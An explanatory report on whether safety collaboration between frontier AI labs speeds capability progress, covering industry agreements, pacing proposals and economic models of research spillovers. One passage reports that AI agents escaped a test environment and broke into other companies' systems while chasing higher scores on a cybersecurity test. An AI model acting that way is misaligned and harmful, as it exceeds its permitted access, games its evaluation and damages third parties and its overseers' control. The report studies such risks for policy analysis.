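# When safety collaboration between frontier AI labs speeds up capabilities

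## How sharing safety work could speed up capabilities

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, and lawmakers have used this to distinguish these companies from the rest of the industry. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

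Frontier AI labs sell competing products and hire each other's researchers. They also work together on safety, which means reducing the harm AI systems might do through misuse or unintended behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI was working on safety problems with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Supporters expect such work to lower risk, but some of it might also speed up capability progress, meaning that the best available models would sooner be able to do more, or to do the same with less compute. The labs would then have better safety methods but less time before the dangers arrive.

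### What passes between the labs

Safety collaboration covers any arrangement in which competing labs share research, tests, information or staff for the stated purpose of reducing harm from AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many forms, from disclosing accidents and near misses to pooling compute and setting common standards. Sorting them by what passes from one lab to another gives three channels through which they could speed up capabilities.

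In joint research, labs exchange methods and findings or carry out a project together. This channel has the most direct connection to capability because it passes on knowledge of how to build and train models.

In shared evaluations, labs test each other's models or adopt the same tests. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Each company learned where its models failed and what the other thought worth testing, without having to explain how it trained its models.

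The least formal channel is the movement of staff between labs. A researcher who leaves one lab's safety team for another's brings what she knows, including things that nobody has written down. The labs don't arrange this transfer, and no contract between them lists what she may share.

### Four routes to faster progress

A shared safety result may itself improve capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also improves performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to other safety advances that give hardly any competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus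 share. How much sharing speeds up capabilities therefore depends largely on which results the labs exchange.

Pooling safety work also avoids duplicated effort. Two labs that both need to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon can build one test together, which frees engineers to work on the next model. Competition authorities have long expected a similar effect in other industries. Felstead quotes a European Union regulation that counts quicker product launches among the benefits of joint research, and US guidelines, in force until 2024, according to which collaboration between competitors might bring goods to market faster. These expectations are about products in general, and nobody has measured the effect for AI safety work. The saved time speeds up capabilities only if a lab puts it into capabilities work, and a lab could use it for more safety research instead.

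Third, safety work may let labs sell and scale up their models sooner. If a shared method stops a coding agent from deleting files it should leave alone, a lab can release the agent months earlier and spend the revenue on chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that alignment difficulties (trouble getting a model to act as its developers intend) may directly hold back capability, because a lab cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system, either as a product or for automating research. Labs can also release models sooner when the danger has not actually fallen. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) discuss the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and so speeds up deployment. They replied that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort at all, but that the field should be on guard later. When a lab goes faster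 because a safety measure has reduced the danger or the downsides of speed, this offsetting response cancels part of the safety gain.

Finally, a shared test can become a target to optimise. If several labs adopt the same test of truthfulness, their teams will train for higher scores. This may also raise the models' general accuracy, because a more accurate model gives more true answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend benchmarks to safety researchers because a good benchmark makes a goal concrete and attracts a large research effort.

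### Routes to slower progress

Collaboration can also slow capabilities. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) sets out, and then qualifies, the traditional economic view that a firm does less research when rivals can exploit its findings, because it keeps less of the return. Each firm waits for the others to fund the research. In safety work, this free-riding can either speed up or slow down capabilities. A lab that relies on a rival's safety findings can cut its own safety team and move the people and chips to capability research, which would speed that research up. Free-riding slows capabilities only where the neglected research would have contributed to them, or where unsolved safety problems are delaying releases.

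More simply, resources diverted to safety are unavailable for capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab in which the two kinds of research draw on the same chips. At full speed, the lab puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Doubling the safety share at the expense of capability research would therefore cut capability research's compute by a tenth. The same tradeoff applies to staff time, since a senior researcher who spends a year on a joint safety project cannot spend that year training the next model.

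Labs can also agree to slow or pause development. Felstead's list includes a pause if certain safety thresholds are breached. Bucknall and colleagues, writing about states rather than companies, distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. A pause needs only coordination, so labs can pause without passing technical knowledge to rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 urging a slowdown in the most advanced systems. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly backed it, though their support is far from an agreed limit.

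### What counts as acceleration

Safety collaboration can speed up or slow down capability progress. A particular arrangement speeds it up if models improve faster than they would have without it, given the same companies, chips, money and rivalry. Rapid progress during a period of collaboration is not enough to show that collaboration sped it up, because AI models have also improved rapidly in periods without much collaboration.

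The scenario without an agreement must also include whatever the labs would have learned from each other anyway. If a lab gives its rival a method that the rival would have worked out from published papers in three months, the agreement saves the rival at most three months on that method, however valuable it is. Nobody can observe the industry both with and without the agreement to check such a figure, so most of the evidence on the subject is indirect.

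Collaboration can raise frontier speed, which is how fast the leading model improves, or catch-up speed, which is how fast a trailing lab closes the gap. Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute, a trailing lab has 50, and a new training method doubles what each unit can do. If the leader has found the method alone, it trains as though it had 200 units against the trailing lab's 50. Sharing the method raises the trailing lab to an effective 100, which cuts the leader's advantage from 4:1 to 2:1 without advancing the frontier. If the labs could only have found the method together, collaboration raises them from 100 and 50 to an effective 200 and 100, which advances the frontier and keeps the leader's advantage at 2:1.

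Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) generalize this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h is how many operations the hardware delivers for that money, and f_a is how much performance the algorithms get out of those operations. Better hardware or algorithms reduce the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given investment buys, so the biggest investors get further (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If everyone gets the improvement equally, the big investors stay ahead while older capabilities spread. A shared safety method would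 affect performance mainly through f_a. If the leader already has the method, sharing it produces an access effect for the other developers but no new performance effect for the leader.

Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish safety cooperation that advances the global frontier from cooperation that helps a rival gain on the leader. Over time, the second can lead to the first, since a leader with a rival close behind may speed up.

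A one-time jump in capability also differs from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose an index of capability climbs 10 points a year. A shared method that adds 5 points once puts the labs six months ahead of where they would have been, and they stay six months ahead. A collaboration that raises the yearly gain from 10 points to 11 adds only one point in the first year, but its total gain matches the jump after five years and exceeds it after that. The distinction is less clear if AI models help with AI research, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, because a jump then also gives the labs better research tools, which raise the rate of progress.

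### Spillover and absorptive capacity

In economics, a knowledge spillover is the benefit a firm gets from another firm's research without paying for it. The spillover rate, written β, is the fraction of a firm's research result that its rival also gains, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Safety collaboration deliberately raises β for some kinds of research and may accidentally raise it for others. The rival may also use what it gains to win customers from the firm that did the research. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2008) treat these effects as two opposing spillovers, a positive one from knowledge and a negative one from lost business, and design their method to distinguish them.

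A firm cannot automatically use knowledge that spills over from another. Cohen and Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that a firm builds much of it as a by-product of its own research. When more outside knowledge is available, a firm therefore has more reason to do the research that lets it use that knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that spillovers within an industry may increase its total research spending for this reason, even though they also let firms free-ride on each other's work.

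Their 1990 article tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. Protection against imitation did more to encourage research in industries that relied on applied science, where they assumed learning to be easier, than in industries that relied on basic science. That fits the theory, since firms that relied on basic science had more to gain from spillovers if they did their own research. Research spending rose with spillovers in chemicals and in electrical equipment, two of the four industries they could examine separately, although the statistical strength of that result varied with the estimation method.

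It is unclear whether spillovers encourage or discourage research at frontier labs. According to Cohen and Levinthal, spillovers are more likely to encourage research where learning is difficult and where a rival's advance does little damage to a firm's own profits. Learning is difficult in AI because the field moves fast and much of the know-how is unwritten. But there are only a few leading labs and they sell close substitutes, so a rival's advance can considerably reduce a lab's profits.

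Cohen and Levinthal point out that members of a research venture need their own researchers who can use its output if they are to profit from it. They are also cautious about hiring as a way to gain this ability, because new technical staff take considerable time to become useful and some of the knowledge that matters is specific to the firm and comes only with experience inside it. A lab that already trains similar models should therefore gain much more from a rival's safety findings, or from hiring one of the rival's former employees, than a company far behind. If collaboration does speed up catching up, it should do so mostly for close competitors.

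### Capability externalities

Whether shared safety knowledge also improves capabilities depends on the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied the standard concept, capabilities externalities, which are improvements in general capabilities that come as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. General capabilities include things such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. In their example, a researcher sets out to improve a model's score on a safety measure. The new model might be safer but otherwise no more capable than the old one, or it might be both safer and better at general tasks.

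Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or by being more honest about what it knows. Knowing more makes a model more capable, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration and honesty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure both how far a method advances its safety goal and how it affects some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the score in Atari games. For example, more accurate image models tend to be better at anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on, so a higher detection score may reflect only a more capable model. Yet some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for improvements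 of that sort and leave general capability to the many people already working on it. They reject the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to have something to study, arguing that plenty of neglected safety problems need no such advance.

Later proposals build on this kind of reporting. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set limit. The paper acknowledges that no canonical line separates capability from alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of dual-use risk, though the risk it addresses is that the technique would help malicious users.

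Such measurements apply to individual methods, so they would miss a collaboration's other effects, such as engineers freed by pooling or a release brought forward by a safety result with no capability value of its own. For the direct route, though, they supply the missing quantity e, the capability gain a method gives to a lab that can use it fully. If β₁ is the spillover rate with the collaboration and β₀ the rate without it, the receiving lab's extra gain is roughly e(β₁ − β₀). For example, if papers and hiring would have passed on 60 percent of the benefit anyway and an agreement raises that to 90 percent, the agreement accounts for 30 percent of e. Sharing a safety method speeds up a rival by this route only when the method has a capability externality and the rival would otherwise have got less of it, or got it later.

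## What the labs have agreed to share

An agreement between labs raises the spillover rate only for the knowledge they share under it. The arrangements that frontier labs have made public since 2023 mostly cover warnings, audits and the pace of development, and hardly any provide for sharing training methods.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The oldest of these arrangements is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

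In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on voluntary information-sharing. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data), and about threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

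Only members take part, and the Forum describes the scope as narrow. The announcement doesn't list exclusions, but the three categories don't cover training methods, product plans, or how fast members develop their models. They also don't cover alignment methods, unless they come up as the fix for a vulnerability.

A vulnerability report has little value for training. If Anthropic tells Google that a certain style of prompt defeats its safeguards, Google can test for the same weakness and block it, but its model gets no better at mathematics or programming. Reports on capabilities of concern are more sensitive because some of those capabilities are also commercially valuable. If one member reported that its model could work autonomously for days, the others would learn that this is achievable and might redirect their research, even if the report left out the method. Often they would have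 learned this anyway. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic publicly announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The Frontier Model Forum has since gone somewhat beyond warnings. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Such a dataset could have commercial value because a lab that can better distinguish a vaccine researcher from a would-be attacker can refuse fewer legitimate requests, which makes its model more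 useful to paying customers.

The results of biological safety tests could also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tiered scheme that weighs this danger against the benefits of transparency when deciding who should see which results.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so support extended well beyond safety teams.

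The petition's signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be better off if all slowed down, but anyone who slows alone loses to the rest. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. But the petition doesn't commit any company to anything or provide for any exchange of technical knowledge.

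*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan for pacing AI development. In the first step, each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and to let third parties confirm it, not halting training.

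Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

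The plan aims to slow capabilities, but two parts of it could give labs knowledge that speeds their progress. First, the evaluators would examine training pipelines as well as finished models. If one organisation placed staff in several labs, those staff would see methods that the labs hide from each other, and only confidentiality rules would keep those methods from spreading. Second, Amodei wants labs to use the extra time to study current models, which he says can offer insight into "how to build AI well" as well as what can go wrong. Some of that insight could improve capabilities. A slowdown of a year or two could still outweigh these gains if the limits held.

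In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. He also wrote that Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals by publishing safety innovations that they can adopt. This works better for a company in the lead, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Where labs already publish their safety methods, a private agreement to share them adds little.

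### The September talks and a planned standards body

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay appeared, OpenAI's global policy chief Chris Lehane disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He described the purpose only as prioritising safety. Claims Journal reported no terms, and spokespeople for the other two companies did not immediately comment. It is unclear whether the three exchanged research, incident reports or only proposals for rules, and whether they discussed limits on speed.

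Lehane and Amodei disagreed publicly about antitrust law. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver, whereas Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. They may have had different activities in mind. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as an illegal restriction of output, while others think existing guidance on sharing cybersecurity information could cover safety coordination. On these views, sharing warnings carries less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

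The three companies also planned a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to create it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The launch was still unconfirmed in early December 2026. The body's effect on speed will depend on its standards. Requiring labs to pass a test before release could delay models that fail, but a common certificate could also help approved models reach cautious customers sooner.

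### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had adopted for AI. The company signatories were Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia. Of these companies, xAI and Nvidia are not members of the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign.

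The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one by one:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
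2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

All four layers operate inside a single company. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the auditors report to that company's board. Rivals meet only under a separate promise to discuss safety standards and best practices regularly. The Accord does not limit the speed of development or create new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"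 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord might still speed up capabilities by increasing sales. Its signatories expect the controls to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and Basu quotes Huang as saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Customers who trust audited models may buy more of them, which would give the labs more money for chips even if they shared no research. But audits take staff time, and a serious finding could delay a release.

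### Which forms could speed up capabilities

Felstead describes the forms that collaboration between labs can take and gives a rationale for each. The table below matches the main forms to the arrangements made so far and to the four routes to faster progress: a direct gain in capability, saved effort, earlier release, and a shared test that becomes a target. Felstead does not discuss these routes, so the last column is inferred from what each form passes between labs.

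| Form of collaboration | Nearest arrangement so far | Routes it could open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Saved effort; test as target |
| Sharing incidents | Forum agreement, where an incident reveals a vulnerability or threat | Saved effort; earlier release |
| Sharing alignment methods, metrics and best practices | Forum guidance and datasets; Accord meetings | All four, with a direct gain mainly from methods |
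| Pooling compute and other resources | The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research | Saved effort; earlier release |
| Building models together | None of the arrangements above | All four |
| Pausing development | Proposals only | None, while the pause holds |
| Setting standards | Planned standards body; Accord meetings | Earlier release; test as target |

The labs have made the least use of the forms of collaboration that could speed up capabilities the most. Felstead has in mind models trained jointly for safety evaluation and benchmarking, not as products. But engineers cannot train even a test model together without discussing data, training settings and what to do when a run fails. Each lab would learn how the other works and have the experience to use what it learned.

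Pooling compute passes on less knowledge, but it can free a lab's own chips. Suppose two labs each have 100 units of compute and put 50 into capability research and 5 into safety, as in the model described earlier. If half of their safety work consists of identical tests, each lab spends 2.5 units on them. Running the tests once on shared machines saves 2.5 units in total, or 1.25 per lab. If both labs put the whole saving into capability research, each increases its capability compute by 2.5 percent. An outside funder who paid for all the safety computing would free 5 units per lab, enough to increase capability compute by 10 percent. A government-funded cluster could therefore speed up capabilities more than one the labs pay for themselves, unless the government required them to maintain their own safety spending.

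Sharing incident reports could speed up capabilities work or slow it down. A lab that learns how a rival's agent escaped its test environment can fix its own environment and release its agents with more confidence, but it may also decide to wait after reading the report. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A similar warning could lead another lab to stop before it has an accident.

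A pause is the only form in the table meant to slow development directly, and so far no lab has made a binding commitment to pause. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a statement changes nothing while every company waits for the others, but it makes outside verification valuable, which is why Amodei begins his plan with embedded evaluators.

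### A moat for the largest labs

Critics suspect that the leading labs want safety rules because such rules would protect them from competitors. After a White House meeting with the major companies, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs had complained in August 2026 about a framework for frontier models that Washington was keeping private. When the September talks became public, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the competing AI company Cohere, called the plans "a cartel by another name". Gomez has his own interest in the outcome, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, was also "deeply suspicious". In remarks that Yildirim quotes, Ferguson objected to companies asking for an antitrust exemption together with regulations that would keep challengers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern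 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Amodei partly confirms this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

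The companies answer that it is normal for competitors to cooperate on safety. Lehane pointed to airlines, which share safety information while competing for passengers, and said OpenAI did not need an exemption. OpenAI also backs a bill that would require outside audits of only the top labs, sparing smaller ones the cost. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before asking other labs to do so. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

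These answers address the cost of the rules better than the question of who writes them. A standards body that three market leaders set up without government oversight would still give those three the first chance to shape the rules. The effect on capabilities is harder to predict. If only members receive useful safety knowledge, they can catch up with each other while outsiders fall behind. With fewer challengers, the leaders might feel less pressure to hurry. Opening the exchange to more companies would reduce the members' advantage, but it would also give those companies any capability benefits the shared material has.

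### Permission and practice

These documents and announcements show what the labs may share or would like to do, which can differ from what they actually share. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of how the Forum's members share information were public. The February 2026 update named some types of material, such as the jailbreak collections, but gave no number of reports, breakdown by company or example of a particular exchange. The Forum withholds some material that it considers too sensitive to publish.

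The labs may share less than the agreement permits. Participation is voluntary, and a lab might hold back a finding that would embarrass it or help a rival. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies were sharing less than the Forum wanted. Labs may also share more than the agreement permits, because engineers discussing a jailbreak could go on to explain how they trained a model to resist it. The term "enhanced safety protocol" could also cover anything from an output filter to a training recipe.

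The knowledge shared under the Forum agreement should do little to speed up capabilities if members share only warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It could speed them up more if members share training methods that also improve general performance.

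## Economic models of research cooperation between rivals

Under the public arrangements between frontier labs, each lab controls its own research budget. Economists have long modelled what happens when competitors go further and share their results, set their budgets together, or both. The models treat these as separate decisions, and one can speed up research while the other slows it down.

### Two firms with spillovers

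Most of this literature builds on the model in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In the model, two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, and after both have done their research, each decides how much to produce. If they produce q1 and q2 units, the price is a − b(q1 + q2), so it falls as total output rises.

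Before any research, a unit costs A to make. Research of size x by one firm lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover rate. Firm i, with rival j, therefore has a unit cost of A − x_i − βx_j. The research costs firm i γx_i²/2, so doubling x_i quadruples the research cost. For an AI lab, a unit could be a million words of model output at a given quality. Research that makes it cheaper counts as capability progress, because the lab can then produce the same output with less compute.

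To solve the model, start with production. Each firm picks the output that maximises its profit given what the other produces, which leads to

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b.

At that output the firm earns bq_i² before paying for research. Now go back to the research decision. One more unit of research raises the firm's own output by (2 − β)/3b, and the firm continues until the extra profit just covers the extra research cost. Since the firms are identical, both choose the same amount:

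x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Suppose instead that the firms set their research budgets together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers. They now also count what each unit of research does to the other firm. The formula for output shows this effect: firm j's research changes firm i's output by (2β − 1)/3b per unit. Adding it to the firm's own gain turns 2 − β into 1 + β, and the joint choice is

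x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

Firms that choose their research levels jointly do more research than firms that choose separately only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means that β must exceed one half. A firm's research takes sales from its rival but also lowers the rival's costs. When β is below one half, the lost sales outweigh the lower costs, so firms that maximize their combined profit do less research. When β is above one half, research helps the rival on balance, and a firm acting alone does too little because it ignores that benefit.

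### A worked example

Let a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. Without research, each firm would make 3.33 units at a cost of 10 each and sell them for 13.33 each. The best measure of progress is each firm's total cost reduction, (1 + β)x, which is x from its own research plus βx from its rival's.

At β = 0.2, firms that choose their research levels separately each do 2.63 units of research and reduce their costs by 3.16. Firms that choose jointly each do 1.59 units and reduce their costs by 1.90. But choosing jointly raises each firm's profit from 12.3 to 13.2, so both have good reason to agree to do less research.

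At β = 0.8, separate choice again reduces costs by 3.16. Each firm now does only 1.75 units of research but benefits more from its rival's. Joint choice raises each firm's research to 3.13 units and the cost reduction to 5.63. When the firms choose separately, spillovers hardly change progress. The cost reduction is 2.86 with no spillovers, peaks at 3.33 when β is 0.5, and returns to 2.86 with full spillovers. However, the firms spend only a quarter as much on research with full spillovers as with none.

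D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that set both research and output jointly, as a merged company would. With the same numbers, the merged company reduces costs by 2.20 at β = 0.2 and by 6.81 at β = 0.8. The second figure is higher than under joint research alone because a monopolist keeps more of what the research earns. Even at β = 0.8, the merged company sells 8.40 units, less than the 8.77 that the two competing firms would sell without any cooperation.

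These comparisons hold β fixed when the firms start to cooperate, which is an odd assumption for an agreement about research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) addressed this in a correction. They expected more spillover among members of an agreement than among outsiders. At β = 1, members communicate and use the results perfectly, for example in integrated laboratories. They also expected more spillover from generic research than from applied development. Much safety research is generic in this sense, since a way of detecting deception in one company's model is often worth trying on another's.

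### Sharing results and sharing budgets

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) treated sharing results and setting budgets as separate decisions. Firms can leave spillovers as they are or share all results, and in either case they can set budgets separately or jointly, which gives four regimes. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) defines all four. Joint budgeting without sharing is called an R&D cartel, sharing without joint budgeting is a research joint venture (RJV), and the combination is an RJV cartel. The original d'Aspremont and Jacquemin agreement is an R&D cartel. Applying d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's equations to all four regimes gives the following cost reductions per firm.

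| Regime | β = 0.2 before any sharing | β = 0.8 before any sharing |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Joint budgets, no extra sharing | 1.90 | 5.63 |
| All results shared, separate budgets | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| All results shared, joint budgets | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Sharing everything while keeping separate budgets reduces progress by about a tenth. Each firm knows that its discoveries will lower its rival's costs as much as its own, so research no longer brings a competitive advantage. An extra unit of research raises the firm's output only half as much as it would without spillovers. Each firm therefore free-rides on the other's research and does only 1.43 units of its own.

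Joint budgets remove the problem. When the firms share results freely and also decide together how much to spend, each does 4 units of research and both benefit from all 8. Hinloopen attributes the improvement to the timing of the agreement, because partners who split the cost before the work begins cannot free-ride on each other afterwards. Full sharing also avoids duplicated work, so the same money produces more. An outsider who knew only that two labs had agreed to "share research" could not tell whether the result would be 2.86 units or 8.

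Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting a single industry-wide research venture into competing ventures sometimes lowers product prices, and that two ventures work best in those cases.

### How solid the free-riding result is

The figure of 8 depends on the generous assumption that the two firms' results add up. If each firm finds a cost saving of 4, each ends up with a saving of 8, as though they never discovered the same thing. In Kamien, Muller and Zang's less favourable model, the spillover is in research spending rather than research results (Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi, 2004, *The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures*). When the firms share everything, each gets the saving that a single lab would get from spending both budgets, with the usual diminishing returns.

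If two firms each spend 16, each firm's costs fall by 8 when their results add up, but by only 5.66, the square root of 32, when their spending adds up. With spillovers in spending and β starting at 0.2, the cost reduction in the example becomes 2.50 without cooperation, 1.54 with joint budgets, 1.25 with sharing alone and 2.86 with both. Free-riding under sharing alone now halves progress instead of reducing it by a tenth. The cost reduction under full cooperation is now 14 percent larger than without cooperation, instead of more than twice as large. The threshold for joint budgets is still one half.

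Later work favours the less generous version, at least where spillovers are large. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, argued that the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) model is questionable in that case because the two firms together have increasing returns to research. Amir, Jin and Troege, in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, proposed as a test that a given budget should always achieve more in one lab than in two independent labs with natural spillovers between them. In the worked example, the 1988 model fails this test once the spillover rate β passes about 0.41. At β = 1, splitting a budget between two labs gives each lab 41 percent more than a single lab would get from the whole budget.

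Whether an economic model should add up rival labs' spending or their discoveries depends on the kind of safety research. Adding up spending suits labs that would otherwise build the same test, while adding up discoveries may suit two interpretability teams that study different parts of how an AI model reasons.

Cost reduction is also an imperfect stand-in for what AI labs do, since they compete largely on the quality of their models. Yang's *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* applies the four regimes to research that improves product quality, where the free-riding result reverses. Under Yang's equations, when β = 0.2 and products are close but not perfect substitutes (1.8 on a scale where 2 means perfect), sharing results while keeping budgets separate raises quality by 67 percent compared with no cooperation. Joint budgets alone lower it by 15 percent, and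 shared results and joint budgets together raise it by 137 percent.

Firms still free-ride in Yang's model, but it does less damage. A firm working alone must spend sixteen times as much to double quality, so a weaker incentive reduces its results only a little, while sharing gives it all of its rival's results. Whether sharing alone slows progress therefore depends on how steeply research costs rise and how far the firms' results overlap. In all three versions, progress is fastest under full sharing with joint budgets.

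The threshold for joint budgets is more robust. Yang's equations also put it at one half when the products are perfect substitutes. It falls as the products become less alike, because a firm's research then takes fewer sales from its rival. Frontier labs sell close substitutes, so their threshold should be near one half.

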